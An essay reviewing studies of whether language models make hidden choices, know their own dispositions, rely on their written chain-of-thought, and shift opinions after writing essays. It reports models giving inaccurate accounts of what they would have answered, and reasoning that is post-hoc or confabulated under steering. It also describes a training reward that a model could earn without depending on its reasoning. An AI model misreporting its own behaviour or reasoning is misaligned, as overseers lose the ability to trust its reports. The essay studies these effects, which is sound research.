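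Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, looked for a hidden number without asking the model to name it. They gave 17 models a conversation in which the assistant had already agreed to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. They then asked "Is the number you're thinking of 1?", and so on up to 10, using 200 separate runs for each number. A participant who has picked a number and answers honestly will say yes to exactly one of the ten questions. The ten probabilities of a yes must therefore add up to 1, whichever numbers such participants pick.

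For 11 of the 17 models the total was below 0.05, and for seven of those it was exactly zero. These models had agreed to think of a number, but then almost always answered no to every number in the range. A few totals were close to 1, including 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.085 for one version of GPT-4o. That doesn't show these models had picked a number, because a model that answered yes to every question one time in ten would also reach 1. When Huang and colleagues changed the range, GPT-4o's total rose to 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3 and fell to 0.08 for numbers from 1 to 20, so its result for 1 to 10 looks like a coincidence.

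When models did say yes, they most often said it to seven, which is also the number people tend to pick. But the models were answering about a number they hadn't picked, so the yeses alone could mislead us into thinking that models and people choose numbers in a similar way.

Another experiment by Huang and colleagues is less convincing. They told models to imagine an object and then answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games, which they attribute to the lack of a remembered object. But it still contradicted itself in 158 games when every question stated what the object was, so most of the contradictions must have had another cause, such as mistakes in comparing objects.

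### Whether hidden reasoning makes the choice real

Many systems hide a model's chain-of-thought from the user. This changes the argument, because the hidden text is still part of the context. Two runs can both reply "DONE" even though the reasoning in one includes "I'll go with 7" and the reasoning in the other includes a different number. In each run, the number enters the context when the model writes it in its reasoning.

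I think this is close enough to a real choice for most purposes, even though a random draw decided it. A person picking a number for a game may have no better reason for their pick. But the text has to stay in the context, and many chat systems discard a model's reasoning at the end of each turn.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, describe a model that made a choice and lost it by the next turn. In November 2025 they asked Gemini 3 to think of a word for a game of Hangman. The summary of its reasoning shows that it settled on "GALAXY". They then asked whether the word contained an A. In its next piece of reasoning, Gemini took the word to be "JUNGLE", and it replied that there was no A.

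They also measured the effect of keeping the reasoning. Four open-weight models each hosted 50 games of Hangman. After four turns, the researchers split the conversation into separate branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate, using five words that all fitted the game so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest. In a second game, the model played a patient with a secret illness. The table gives the percentage of games passed.

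| Model | Hangman, reasoning discarded | Hangman, reasoning kept | Illness, reasoning discarded | Illness, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 | 2 | 66 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 | 26 | 54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 12 | 16 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 14 | 82 |

Keeping the reasoning greatly improved the Hangman results. A short private note, updated in a separate step after each turn, worked about as well, with pass rates of 76% to 100% for the best version. But a stored choice isn't always enough. In the illness game, Qwen3 32B barely improved and often revealed the illness, which counted as a failure.

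Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that no model can play such games properly if it sees only the public conversation. Suppose the board shows "_ a _ e" and the secret word could be "cake" or "game". If the player guesses K, the right reply depends on the secret word. But the conversation is the same in both cases, so the model's reply distribution is also the same and can't be right for both words.

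The proof works only if the secret varies from game to game. A model that always chose "planet" could answer every guess correctly with no memory, and nothing in the conversation would reveal the word. This is the same exception as the shared choice in Shkolnikov's experiment. It is plausible because "planet" was the word GPT-OSS 120B revealed most often. But that model passed only 12% of its games without its earlier reasoning, so in practice having a favourite word did not replace remembering the secret.

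The timing of the reasoning also matters. In a number trick that Huang and colleagues adapted, the player thinks of four numbers, repeats them, and then moves and removes numbers as instructed until two remain, which always match. Without written reasoning, no model produced a matching pair in more than 26% of trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, did so in all 150. But the earlier replies in the conversation, such as "I've got 4 numbers", were scripted, so DeepSeek-R1 could pick its numbers only when it reasoned about the final question. Its perfect score shows that it could carry out the procedure, but not that it had any numbers in mind at the time of those earlier replies.

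### What models say they would have answered

A model that has no record of other runs might still be able to describe accurately how it tends to answer. In *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) tested this by asking ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 for their favourite animal, ten times each in new chats. They said octopus 37 times out of 40.

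He then opened new chats and first asked the models for their second-favourite animal. They answered octopus 11 times out of 12. When he then asked for their favourite, they mostly named crows, ravens or the crow family. In the ten chats where the octopus was named only as second favourite, he asked whether they would have said octopus if he had started with the favourite. All ten answers were no or probably not. When he asked how often they would name the octopus as their favourite, the models gave figures between 0% and 30%. Grok insisted on 0% and called the crow its "genuine, consistent #1".

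The samples are small, and the exact rate depends on the models and the set-up. In *AI loves octopuses*, Sean Harrington asked 22 models 113 times each and got octopus only 37% of the time, followed by dolphin (24%) and dog (12%). Schwitzgebel wondered whether the chatbots were using information about him. But he compared two orders of the same questions on the same four models, and the difference is too large for sampling to explain.

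The most likely explanation is that these models usually answer "octopus" to any question about a favourite animal, including a second favourite. After that, they have to name another animal for first place, and the crow is a natural candidate. The ranking of crow above octopus then exists only in that conversation, but the models treat it as if it had existed all along.

Their mistake is understandable, since the conversation gave them good evidence for the wrong answer. A person who had just ranked crows above octopuses would say the same thing and probably be right. Other tests avoid this problem by asking about a model's behaviour in a separate context. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) added a short misleading statement to a maths problem whose answer was 623. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine runs out of ten, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten. When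 shown both versions and asked whether the change would alter their answer, both models said no.

Models' estimates of their own output distributions can also be wrong. Zeng and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate how likely its solution to a programming task was to use certain built-in functions. Its estimate was 92%, but only one of its five solutions used them. They picked this example because the estimate failed, but the small sample is unlikely to explain the error. If the true rate were 92%, the chance of at most one solution in five using such a function would be about 1 in 5,000.

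Across the full set of tasks, models predicted their own behaviour somewhat better than a simple rule based on their average behaviour did, and training improved the predictions. But training did not consistently make a model better than other models at predicting itself. Qwen, for example, could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, although one other pair of models did show an advantage for self-prediction. Much of a model's apparent self-knowledge may therefore be general knowledge of how models behave.

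People also mispredict what they would do, so these errors aren't unique to models. But a model's predictions are easier to check. It takes a few minutes to find out what a model would have said if the questions had come in the other order, and nobody can find that out for a particular person.

### Whether a disposition is belief enough

One natural objection is that people don't store most of their beliefs as ready-made sentences either. Almost everyone believes that a teapot is smaller than Paris, though hardly anyone has ever thought about it. Believing it seems to mean being ready to say so when asked and to act accordingly. If that is enough for a person to have a belief, a model's disposition to give an answer should be enough too, even though nothing happened inside the model before the question.

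Several theories of belief support this. Schwitzgebel (2026) defends one of them, dispositionalism, and argues that the rival view that beliefs are representations stored in the mind assumes too much about how minds are built. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* acknowledges that many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation of truth. In decision theory, for instance, suitable preferences are enough to define a person's beliefs. Smolin and Wilder describe a similar position, interpretationism, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. Their predictions about the most capable models stayed accurate even for a type of decision and a subject area that they had left out when fitting their statistical model.

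For beliefs, the objection seems right. A model that affirms that Fincher directed *Fight Club* under almost any wording of the question, and answers related questions consistently, meets these theories' requirements for belief. An occasional "no" from random sampling doesn't show that the model lacks the belief, just as a slip of the tongue doesn't show that a person lacks one.

A choice is an event, so being disposed to choose something is different from having chosen it. Someone who would probably say seven if asked for a number has not yet picked seven. When a model outputs "I chose 7", the statement describes an earlier event, and it can be false however likely the model is to pick 7.

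The models in the secret-number experiments don't meet a dispositionalist's standard for having chosen a number. A dispositionalist could reasonably say that having chosen seven is a disposition to say yes to seven, no to every other number, and seven again when asked later. Most of the models that Huang and colleagues tested said no to all ten numbers, and Shkolnikov's models named different options from one run to the next. Once a choice was in the context, his models had the right disposition almost perfectly. Both theories of belief therefore lead to the same conclusion about these experiments.

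The favourite animals are a harder case because it isn't obvious whose disposition is in question. David Chalmers has suggested that the thing we talk to may be best seen as the thread (a single conversation) rather than the model behind it. On this view, asking for a second favourite first might create a new speaker who really does like crows best. Schwitzgebel replies that the models' answers are still wrong. If the speaker existed before the first question, it would have said octopus. If it didn't, it should have said that it wouldn't have existed had he asked a different question.

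Smolin and Wilder make the question of who holds a belief measurable. They let a model reason for a while, split the run into several branches, and compare the beliefs they infer from each. They found that beliefs shifted enough during reasoning that it is sometimes useful to distinguish a particular run's beliefs from those of the underlying model.

The same distinction applies to the animal preferences. The liking for octopuses is a property of the model, since it appears across fresh contexts, and researchers can measure it by asking many times and reporting the whole distribution of answers. The preference for crows is specific to the conversation that produced it. When a model's output refers to an earlier decision, researchers can look for that decision in the full text of the run, including any reasoning the system has kept.

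## Written reasoning as working memory

When people explain a choice aloud, their thinking may be the same as it would have been in silence. A model's chain-of-thought is input for the answer that follows, so the model can use it to work out that answer, as people use figures on paper in long division. Researchers can test in several ways whether a particular answer depended on it.

### Why writing lets a model compute more

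Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in layers. The model first turns each token in its context into a list of numbers, called activations. Each layer then updates every token's list, using the previous layer's lists for that token and the tokens before it. The model computes the scores for the next token from the last token's list in the top layer.

This limits how many steps can build on one another in a single pass. At layer 20, a position can use what earlier positions had computed by layer 19, but nothing from later layers. A result computed near the top is therefore unavailable to the layers below it unless the model writes it down. The new token then enters at the first layer on the next pass, and every layer can build on it.

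Suppose a model must work out the final order of five different cups after a long list of swaps, each between two cups. If it writes down the new order after each swap, it only has to work out one swap at a time. If it must answer immediately, it has to fit all the swaps into its layers. It could save steps by combining swaps 1 and 2, swaps 3 and 4, and so on in parallel. Repeatedly combining the results in pairs would reduce 100 swaps to about seven rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers is fixed.

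Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. If a circuit of T simple logic gates can solve a problem, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it by writing about T intermediate tokens. This raises the number of operations it can perform in sequence from the number of layers to T.

The limits without such tokens are much tighter. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the known results, most of which assume that the precision of the model's arithmetic grows slowly with the input length n. Under that assumption, a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can handle. If it first writes roughly log n tokens, it still can't solve problems outside that class. If the number of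 tokens can grow as any polynomial in n, transformers with a simplified form of attention can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Computer scientists believe that this last class is larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. There is, however, a proof about transformers whose arithmetic has a fixed number of digits, as in real systems. They can't track the cups through arbitrarily long lists if they answer at once, but they can if they write a number of tokens proportional to the length of the list.

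Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four kinds of problem. A model can do the first, modular addition, in parallel, and a single layer was enough for its simplest version. The others were combining rearrangements (like the cups), squaring a number repeatedly, and evaluating logic circuits. On these three, the models needed many layers or failed altogether without intermediate steps, but a few layers were enough with them.

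These theorems show that some setting of the weights can perform the task. As *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) points out, they don't show that training finds that setting. They also don't show that a model needs written steps to answer a particular question, since many are easy enough to answer in one pass.

People can use words as working memory too. In the n-back task, a participant sees a series of letters and says whether the current one matches the letter two or three places back. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) found that models did significantly better when they wrote out the recent letters each time, and compared this to verbal rehearsal, which people in such experiments don't have time for. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) note that both people and models do better on some reasoning tasks when encouraged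 to think step by step, though it is unclear whether they benefit for similar reasons. So for both people and models, whether the reasons they give are only commentary depends on whether the task needs the words.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning

If a model has worked out its answer before it starts writing its reasoning, its activations at that point should contain some trace of the answer. Researchers look for this trace with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from the activations.

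Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* with five models and four kinds of yes-or-no question. The questions asked whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from some premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sport was plausible. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the activations at the final colon. To build the probe, the researchers took 500 training questions and averaged the activations separately for those the model went on to answer "yes" and those it went on to answer "no". The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and the probe scores a new question by how closely its activations point that way.

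A probe score of 0.9 means the probe correctly ranks 90% of pairs in which the model will answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. Guessing scores 0.5. The table gives results for the largest model, Gemma 2 9B. The last two columns come from tests on 50 correct answers per task, in which Cox and colleagues either removed the reasoning or edited it to imply the opposite answer.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Early probe score | Answers changed, reasoning removed (%) | Answers changed, reasoning falsified (%) |
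|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4 | 87.8 | 0.999 | 2 | 70 |
| Logic | 65.4 | 89.6 | 0.878 | 20 | 38 |
| Social judgments | 89.8 | 88.6 | 0.996 | 0 | 18 |
| Sport | 77.8 | 89.0 | 0.956 | 52 | 54 |

The clearest contrast is between logic and social judgments. Reasoning raised accuracy on the logic questions from 65.4% to 89.6%, and the early probe scored 0.878, its lowest for this model. On the social questions, reasoning didn't help, and the probe predicted the model's answers almost perfectly. We would expect this if the model works out its logic answers as it writes but settles its social judgments before it starts. The other four models showed a similar difference, with probe scores of 0.69 to 0.78 on logic and at least 0.99 on social judgments.

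These models are small and date from 2024, and their developers hadn't trained them specifically to reason at length before answering. In an appendix, Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-OSS 20B, which has that training. Its early probe scored above 0.9 on anachronisms and considerably lower on the other three tasks. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models work out more of the answer during the reasoning.

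But reasoning models can also have readable answers from the start. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a model would call a tool, meaning an outside program such as a weather service, or reply without one. They tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests. Before the first word of reasoning, the probe scored above 0.9 in all four combinations and above 0.95 in three. The score then fell to its lowest point about 5% of the way into the reasoning and climbed to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's early reading matched its final one more than 80% of the time. GPT-OSS 20B's tool choices were also readable from the start, although its answers to most of Cox and colleagues' questions were much harder to read early. Its reasoning training can't explain that difference, so the task must matter too.

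Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found a decision that seems to form late. Their model, Qwen3-8B, followed a group conversation and decided at given moments whether to speak or stay silent. Before the model's reasoning, a probe for the decision scored 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 that a classifier got from the conversation text alone. After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976. Mendi and Bent then trained a copy of the model to give its decision directly, and a probe on that copy scored 0.997 at the end of the prompt. The conversations therefore contained enough information for an early decision, but the original model didn't make one.

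The score of 0.976 is not very informative, because the model had already written out its reasoning by then, and Mendi and Bent warn that a late probe may simply be detecting that text. The early score and its comparison with the text are more informative. A similar comparison would strengthen the tool-choice result, because some requests came with no tools, so a probe could score well just by detecting whether the prompt listed a suitable one.

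### Pushing the model towards the other answer

A probe may pick up information that the model never uses. To test whether the direction the probe reads has any effect, researchers steer the model, which means adding that direction to its activations while it writes, and see whether the answer changes.

When Cox and colleagues did this, answers flipped more often than when they added a random direction of the same size. The reasoning often changed to fit the new answer. One model, pushed towards "yes", wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that a sentence about him was plausible. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, because the model supports its new answer with a false premise. In other cases the premises stayed true but the conclusion no longer followed from them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and then rejected the statement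 that limes were the cheapest.

Cox and colleagues see the coherent but false arguments as evidence that steering changed the answer without wrecking the model's ability to reason. But by their own count, steering seems to have damaged the reasoning too in many cases. They had another model classify the steered reasoning, then rechecked a random sample of 200 cases. In the first round, the model had labelled 47 of these as confabulation, 40 as having true premises but the wrong conclusion, and 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow.

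The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer. As Cox and colleagues acknowledge, it may therefore have changed the choice between "(A)" and "(B)" at the last moment, which would not be evidence of an earlier decision. Stopping the steering just before the answer would distinguish a last-moment effect from an effect on an earlier decision. With GPT-OSS 20B, steering was hardly more effective than steering in a random direction, even on anachronisms, where the probe could predict the answer early.

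Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success with reasoning models. At the strongest setting, steering flipped between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, the set of requests and the direction of steering. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. In one example, a user asked to hear "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Normally Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play the song, but under steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

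Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it reasoned before answering, which suggests that the reasoning affected its choices and didn't just justify choices that the steering had already fixed. On one set of requests, the strongest push towards calling a tool flipped 62% of choices with reasoning and 29% without, and the push away from tools flipped 49% and 18%. The added text probably gave the steering more chances to act, either because each distorted sentence led to the next or because the steering applied to more tokens.

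### Taking the reasoning away

A more direct test is to delete the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, followed by "So the best answer is:". In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of answers changed. They conclude that the final answer usually doesn't depend on the written reasoning.

The sport questions show why this test is hard to interpret. Removing the reasoning changed 52% of Gemma 2 9B's correct answers, but the model got 77.8% of these questions right when asked to answer directly. The 22.2% it missed could make up at most a quarter of the 89.0% it got right with reasoning (22.2 / 89.0). So at least half of the changes must have a cause other than a need for reasoning. Most likely, replacing the expected reasoning with an ellipsis disrupted the model's answers.

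A low score on an early probe doesn't show that the reasoning was necessary, because a simple probe at a single token can miss an answer the model can give without reasoning. On logic, the early probe for Qwen 2.5 3B scored only 0.690, but none of the 50 answers changed when Cox and colleagues removed the reasoning.

Mendi and Bent designed a control for this kind of confusion. Cutting Qwen3-8B's reasoning short changed many of its decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. The changes alone therefore don't show that the model relied on what it had written. Without its usual reasoning, it falls back on a crude default of speaking up almost every time, and any disruption pushes it towards that default. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved its decisions back towards the originals, so the content did matter, but its effect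 was modest and much smaller than the uncontrolled test had suggested.

They also tried to train the model to depend more on its reasoning by rewarding correct decisions that changed when they cut the reasoning short, but this didn't work. The reward had the same flaw as the uncontrolled test: a model can earn it if its decision depends on having some text in the usual place, whatever the text says.

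### Whether an early answer is a decision

At a temperature of zero, the prompt determines the final answer before the reasoning begins, even if the model needs every line of that reasoning to reach it. The product of 47 and 86 is likewise fixed before anyone works it out. So when people call reasoning post-hoc because the answer was "already determined", they need to mean that the model had worked out the answer before writing the reasoning, not just that the answer was predictable in principle.

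A simple probe is better evidence of this than it might seem, because it can only compute a weighted sum of the activations and so can't solve a logic puzzle itself. If it can recover the solution from the activations, the model must have done most of the solving. The argument is weaker when the answer depends on something obvious in the prompt. A stranger can predict from the weather forecast whether you will take an umbrella before you have thought about it, and a probe that detects a suitable tool may be making the same kind of prediction.

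As with the secret choices, if two runs of the same prompt end with different answers, their shared starting state can't have determined the answer. When a model answers a question "yes" in 70% of runs, no early probe can correctly predict more than 70% of its answers to that question. The near-perfect scores on social judgments therefore imply that the models' answers hardly varied between runs, which fits the idea that the models had settled on them in advance. Repeating each question ten or twenty times would measure this variation directly, without a probe.

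A model may still change an answer it has worked out in advance. On anachronisms, the early probe scored at least 0.988 for every model, and removing the reasoning changed at most 14% of answers. But when Cox and colleagues gave the models reasoning that implied the opposite answer, 52% to 78% of answers changed. On social judgments, the same test changed only 10% to 38%. So the early answer on anachronisms was more like a leaning, which persisted only because the model's own reasoning rarely contradicted it.

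A language model's written reasoning may have had no effect on its answer, even though different reasoning in the same place would have changed the answer. When we say that a person's reasons came after the decision, we usually imply that arguing with those reasons would be pointless, but this doesn't necessarily hold for a model.

### When giving reasons does harm

Asking people for their reasons can change what they prefer, so those reasons aren't only commentary. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste and rate strawberry jams, and asked some of them to analyse why they felt as they did. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the ratings of students who gave no reasons correlated 0.55 with those of trained experts, compared with 0.11 for students who did. In a second study, 243 students chose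 college courses, and those who analysed their reasons again agreed less with expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler think that giving reasons draws attention to features that are easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and that people then base their preference on those features.

The jam result is open to doubt. The MIT Press Reader notes that most students tasted all five jams before explaining their reactions to any of them, so they may have been relying on poor memories of the taste. The five students in an early version who gave their reasons right after tasting each jam agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too small a sample to settle much.

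Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, asked whether tasks that people do worse when they think in words are also worse for models that reason. They chose six such tasks from the psychological literature and gave them to the leading models of the time. Reasoning clearly did harm in three:

- **Artificial grammar.** The model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and judged whether a new string followed them too. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% when it reasoned first.
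- **Faces.** The model picked out a photograph of a person it had just seen, from among others who fitted the same description. Accuracy fell for all six models, in GPT-4o's case from 64.0% to 51.2%.
- **Rules with exceptions.** The model learned labels for ten vehicles. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. GPT-4o learned all the labels in 2.9 rounds on average without reasoning and needed 12.5 with it.

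With reasoning, GPT-4o got stuck at labelling about eight in ten vehicles correctly, the same share the general rule gets right. People who try to explain the labels tend to make the same mistake. But the harm disappeared when the prompt firmly told the models to match licence plates, so it came from the kind of reasoning they did by default, not from reasoning in general.

For faces, the models' resemblance to people may be superficial. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a replication in which people who described a man they had seen on video were later worse at recognising him. When people waited 20 minutes before describing him, 22 laboratories found a drop of 16 percentage points. The drop was much smaller when people described him immediately, which suggests that words interfere with a fading memory. That explanation can't apply to the models, because they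 had no delay and the photograph was still in their context when they answered.

Reasoning didn't consistently harm performance on the other three tasks. People get worse at spotting a contradiction after explaining how both statements could be true, but on one set of questions GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53.2% to 93.9% with reasoning. Liu and colleagues point out that the people in the original experiment had no training in logic, while models are trained on a great deal of it. On a puzzle about tilting cups, which people solve better by imagining the movement than by thinking in words, reasoning made no significant difference to the models' performance, presumably because they have no such imagery to disrupt.

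The last task was choosing the best of four apartments from a long list of features. In a 2004 study, people chose worse after deliberating than after being distracted. Most of the models chose better with reasoning. Liu and colleagues attributed the difference to memory, because a model can look back at every feature and a person can't. Models and people do differ in this way, but deliberating may not actually make people choose worse. In a later experiment with almost 400 people, around 60% chose the best option whether they deliberated or not.

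Human psychology was still a good guide to where models would fail. Liu and colleagues compared their results with 378 earlier measurements of how reasoning affects accuracy. They drew 100,000 random samples from these, each the size of their own set, and none had as large an average drop in accuracy. The human findings are therefore useful for choosing what to test, even where the cause is different.

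Reasoning can also make newer models' answers worse. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), accuracy often rises and then falls as the reasoning gets longer. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended reasoning helped with questions about what people mean in social situations but hurt on some trick questions, where the first intuition was sometimes right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that, on questions about what other people believe, models failed more often when they reasoned longer. Harder questions could explain both the longer reasoning and the failures, but limiting the length of the reasoning helped, so length was probably part of the cause. The models also tended to start from the answer options and look for a justification, and they did better when they had to reason before matching their conclusion to an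 option.

### Improved or merely changed

With a factual question, we can tell whether reasoning made the answer better. But accuracy alone can hide how many answers reasoning changed. If reasoning corrected ten answers out of 100 and spoiled ten others, accuracy would stay the same even though a fifth of the answers had changed. The removal test is therefore a useful addition for social judgments. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy hardly moved on these, and none of its answers changed when the reasoning was removed, so the reasoning seems to have made no difference.

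With preferences, we can count the 20 changes but have no answer key for sorting them into improvements and mistakes. Wilson and Schooler used experts' opinions as a substitute. But a student who prefers a different jam after thinking about it hasn't clearly made a mistake, even if the experts dislike that jam. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that a change of attitude doesn't by itself show that giving reasons is harmful, and that the new attitude could be better informed, but they argue that giving reasons can have bad consequences.

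The apartment task has the same difficulty. In Liu and colleagues' version, one apartment is "best" because GPT-4o rated how much each feature would impress an average tenant. In similar experiments with people, researchers decided how much each feature of a car should count, and sometimes gave cupholders as much weight as fuel economy. In later studies, participants rated how much each feature mattered to them, and most had chosen the car their own ratings favoured, however they made the decision.

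We can still test whether reasoning makes a preference depend on things that shouldn't matter. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, for example, reasoning made Llama 3.1 8B much more likely to pick whichever investment came first. We can tell that this is a change for the worse without knowing which investment is better.

A model's preference can stay the same when the options are reordered and still depend on whether the model reasons. For example, a model might reliably choose the safer investment when it answers at once and the riskier one after reasoning. We could ask a person a month later which choice they were happier with, but a model in a fresh context has no experience since the choice to draw on. Asking it which answer it stands by is another elicitation, which it can also answer with or without reasoning. Calling the reasoned answer its real preference would require an argument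 beyond these experiments, so it is better to report both answers.

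## When a model reads its own earlier words

A model's chain-of-thought and everything else it has written in the conversation become input for its answer. When its later opinions match its earlier words, those words may have influenced it as any text in the context can. But the model may also have used them as evidence about itself, with an inference such as "I praised this politician, so I must approve of him". Only that kind of inference would be self-perception in Bem's sense.

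### Telling influence from inference

How much an essay persuades readers depends mainly on its content, but what they can learn from it about the writer also depends on why the writer wrote it. A speech you wrote is some evidence of what you already thought, unless your employer ordered you to write it. A colleague's speech is no evidence of what you already thought, even if it persuades you.

Psychologists look for two signs that people are drawing conclusions from their own behaviour. People's own words should affect their views more than someone else's, and words they chose to write should affect their views more than words they had to write. Dissonance theory also predicts both signs, so finding them would be evidence against the idea that people are influenced equally by whatever they read, but would not show whether dissonance or inference from behaviour explains the effect.

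A language model's output depends only on its weights and the context, so it makes no difference who actually wrote a passage if the whole context is identical. Authorship can affect the model only through clues in the text, such as the markers chat software uses to separate the user's words from the model's, or a statement in the prompt about who wrote something.

### Essays for and against Putin

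In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) adapted a standard dissonance experiment for GPT-4o. With ChatGPT's memory feature off, they had the model write 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution. In the prompts for the Putin essays, they told the model it could freely choose which kind to write, but that one kind would be more useful. They then announced an unrelated task and told the model to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions" of Putin. It rated him on four seven-point scales, including his overall leadership and his effect on Russia. They asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that one rating couldn't affect another. Because ChatGPT's ratings drifted between days and accounts, they ran one chat of each kind together on the same account and day.

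The ratings were 1.04 standard deviations above the overall average after the favourable essays, 1.03 below it after the critical ones, and almost exactly average after the essays on statistics.

Lehr and colleagues recognised that the text alone could have caused this, which they call a "context window effect". They reasoned that such an effect should be equally strong whether or not the model had a choice. In a second study they ran 900 chats, 150 in each of six conditions. In half the chats they offered the model the same nominal choice as before, and in the other half they demanded an essay. The table gives the average rating of Putin in each condition, again in standard deviations.

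| Essay | No choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Control | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |
| Gap between for and against | 1.759 | 2.322 |

Psychologists usually divide a gap like this by the typical spread of ratings within the groups, which was 0.545 without choice and 0.556 with it. The result, Cohen's d, rose from 3.23 to 4.18. Lehr and colleagues had predicted that choice would make no difference, since a machine presumably has no sense of agency. They concluded that GPT-4o has developed a functional analogue of the human sense of self, though they think this is probably mimicry and does not imply consciousness.

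The researchers also checked whether the effect arose because the model wrote better essays when it had a choice. Another model, Claude 3.5, rated all 600 essays for quality and for how positive they were about Putin. Adjusting for those ratings hardly changed the effect of choice.

The effect of choice is large enough to take seriously, but about three quarters of the gap (1.759 / 2.322) appeared without choice. Most of the essays' effect can therefore be explained without it, and the case for a sense of self rests on the remaining quarter.

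That quarter doesn't look much like dissonance, which arises when people act against their attitudes. If GPT-4o normally has a low opinion of Putin, writing against him creates no conflict to resolve. Yet compared with the control essays, choice strengthened the effect of the critical essays by 0.27, about as much as the 0.29 for the favourable ones. Self-perception theory fits this result better, since Fazio, Zanna and Cooper argued that it applies when behaviour roughly agrees with what a person already thinks.

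Having a choice could affect the opinions a model later expresses even if the model has no sense of self. Bem's listeners inferred a stranger's attitude from what he said and how much he was paid to say it, and they would presumably have inferred less if he had been following orders. A model trained on human text has probably learned to make such inferences about people in general. It could treat the assistant as one more character, and give that character warmer opinions of Putin if it had volunteered to praise him than if it had been required to. Bem thought that people infer their own attitudes in much the same way, so this would still be a kind of self-perception, even if the model were only keeping a character consistent, as a novelist does.

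Lehr and colleagues describe their effects as far larger than those seen in people. That comparison is misleading because Cohen's d depends on how much the participants differ from one another. For example, if an essay moved ratings by one point on a seven-point scale, d would be 0.67 for people whose ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, but 2.5 for runs of a single model whose ratings had a standard deviation of 0.4.

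### The objection that any essay would do

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that the context window is not a rival hypothesis, because everything a model does is a function of its context. They are right, but a model that inferred an attitude from its own words would also do so through its context, so showing that an effect comes from the context doesn't rule out self-perception.

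They also point out that arbitrary changes in the wording or format of a prompt can alter a model's output dramatically. An order and an offer of choice are worded differently, so one may shift the ratings more for reasons unrelated to freedom. A simple check would be to phrase both the order and the offer in several ways. If choice itself matters, every version of the offer should produce a bigger gap than every version of the order.

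Their main evidence comes from repeating the first Putin study three times. Each time, the model wrote the essay in some runs, and the user's message supplied it in others. They ran one version in the ordinary chat interface, another through the developers' programming interface, and a third with the entire exchange in a single block of text, tagging each part as the model's or the user's. In all three, the ratings of Putin moved in the direction of the essay, whoever had written it.

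This shows that an essay can sway a model that didn't write it. But other people's essays persuade human readers too, and nobody takes that as evidence against self-perception in people. The question is whether an essay has more effect when the model appears to be its author. Cummins and colleagues also didn't vary choice, so their experiments don't test the main result of Lehr and colleagues' second study.

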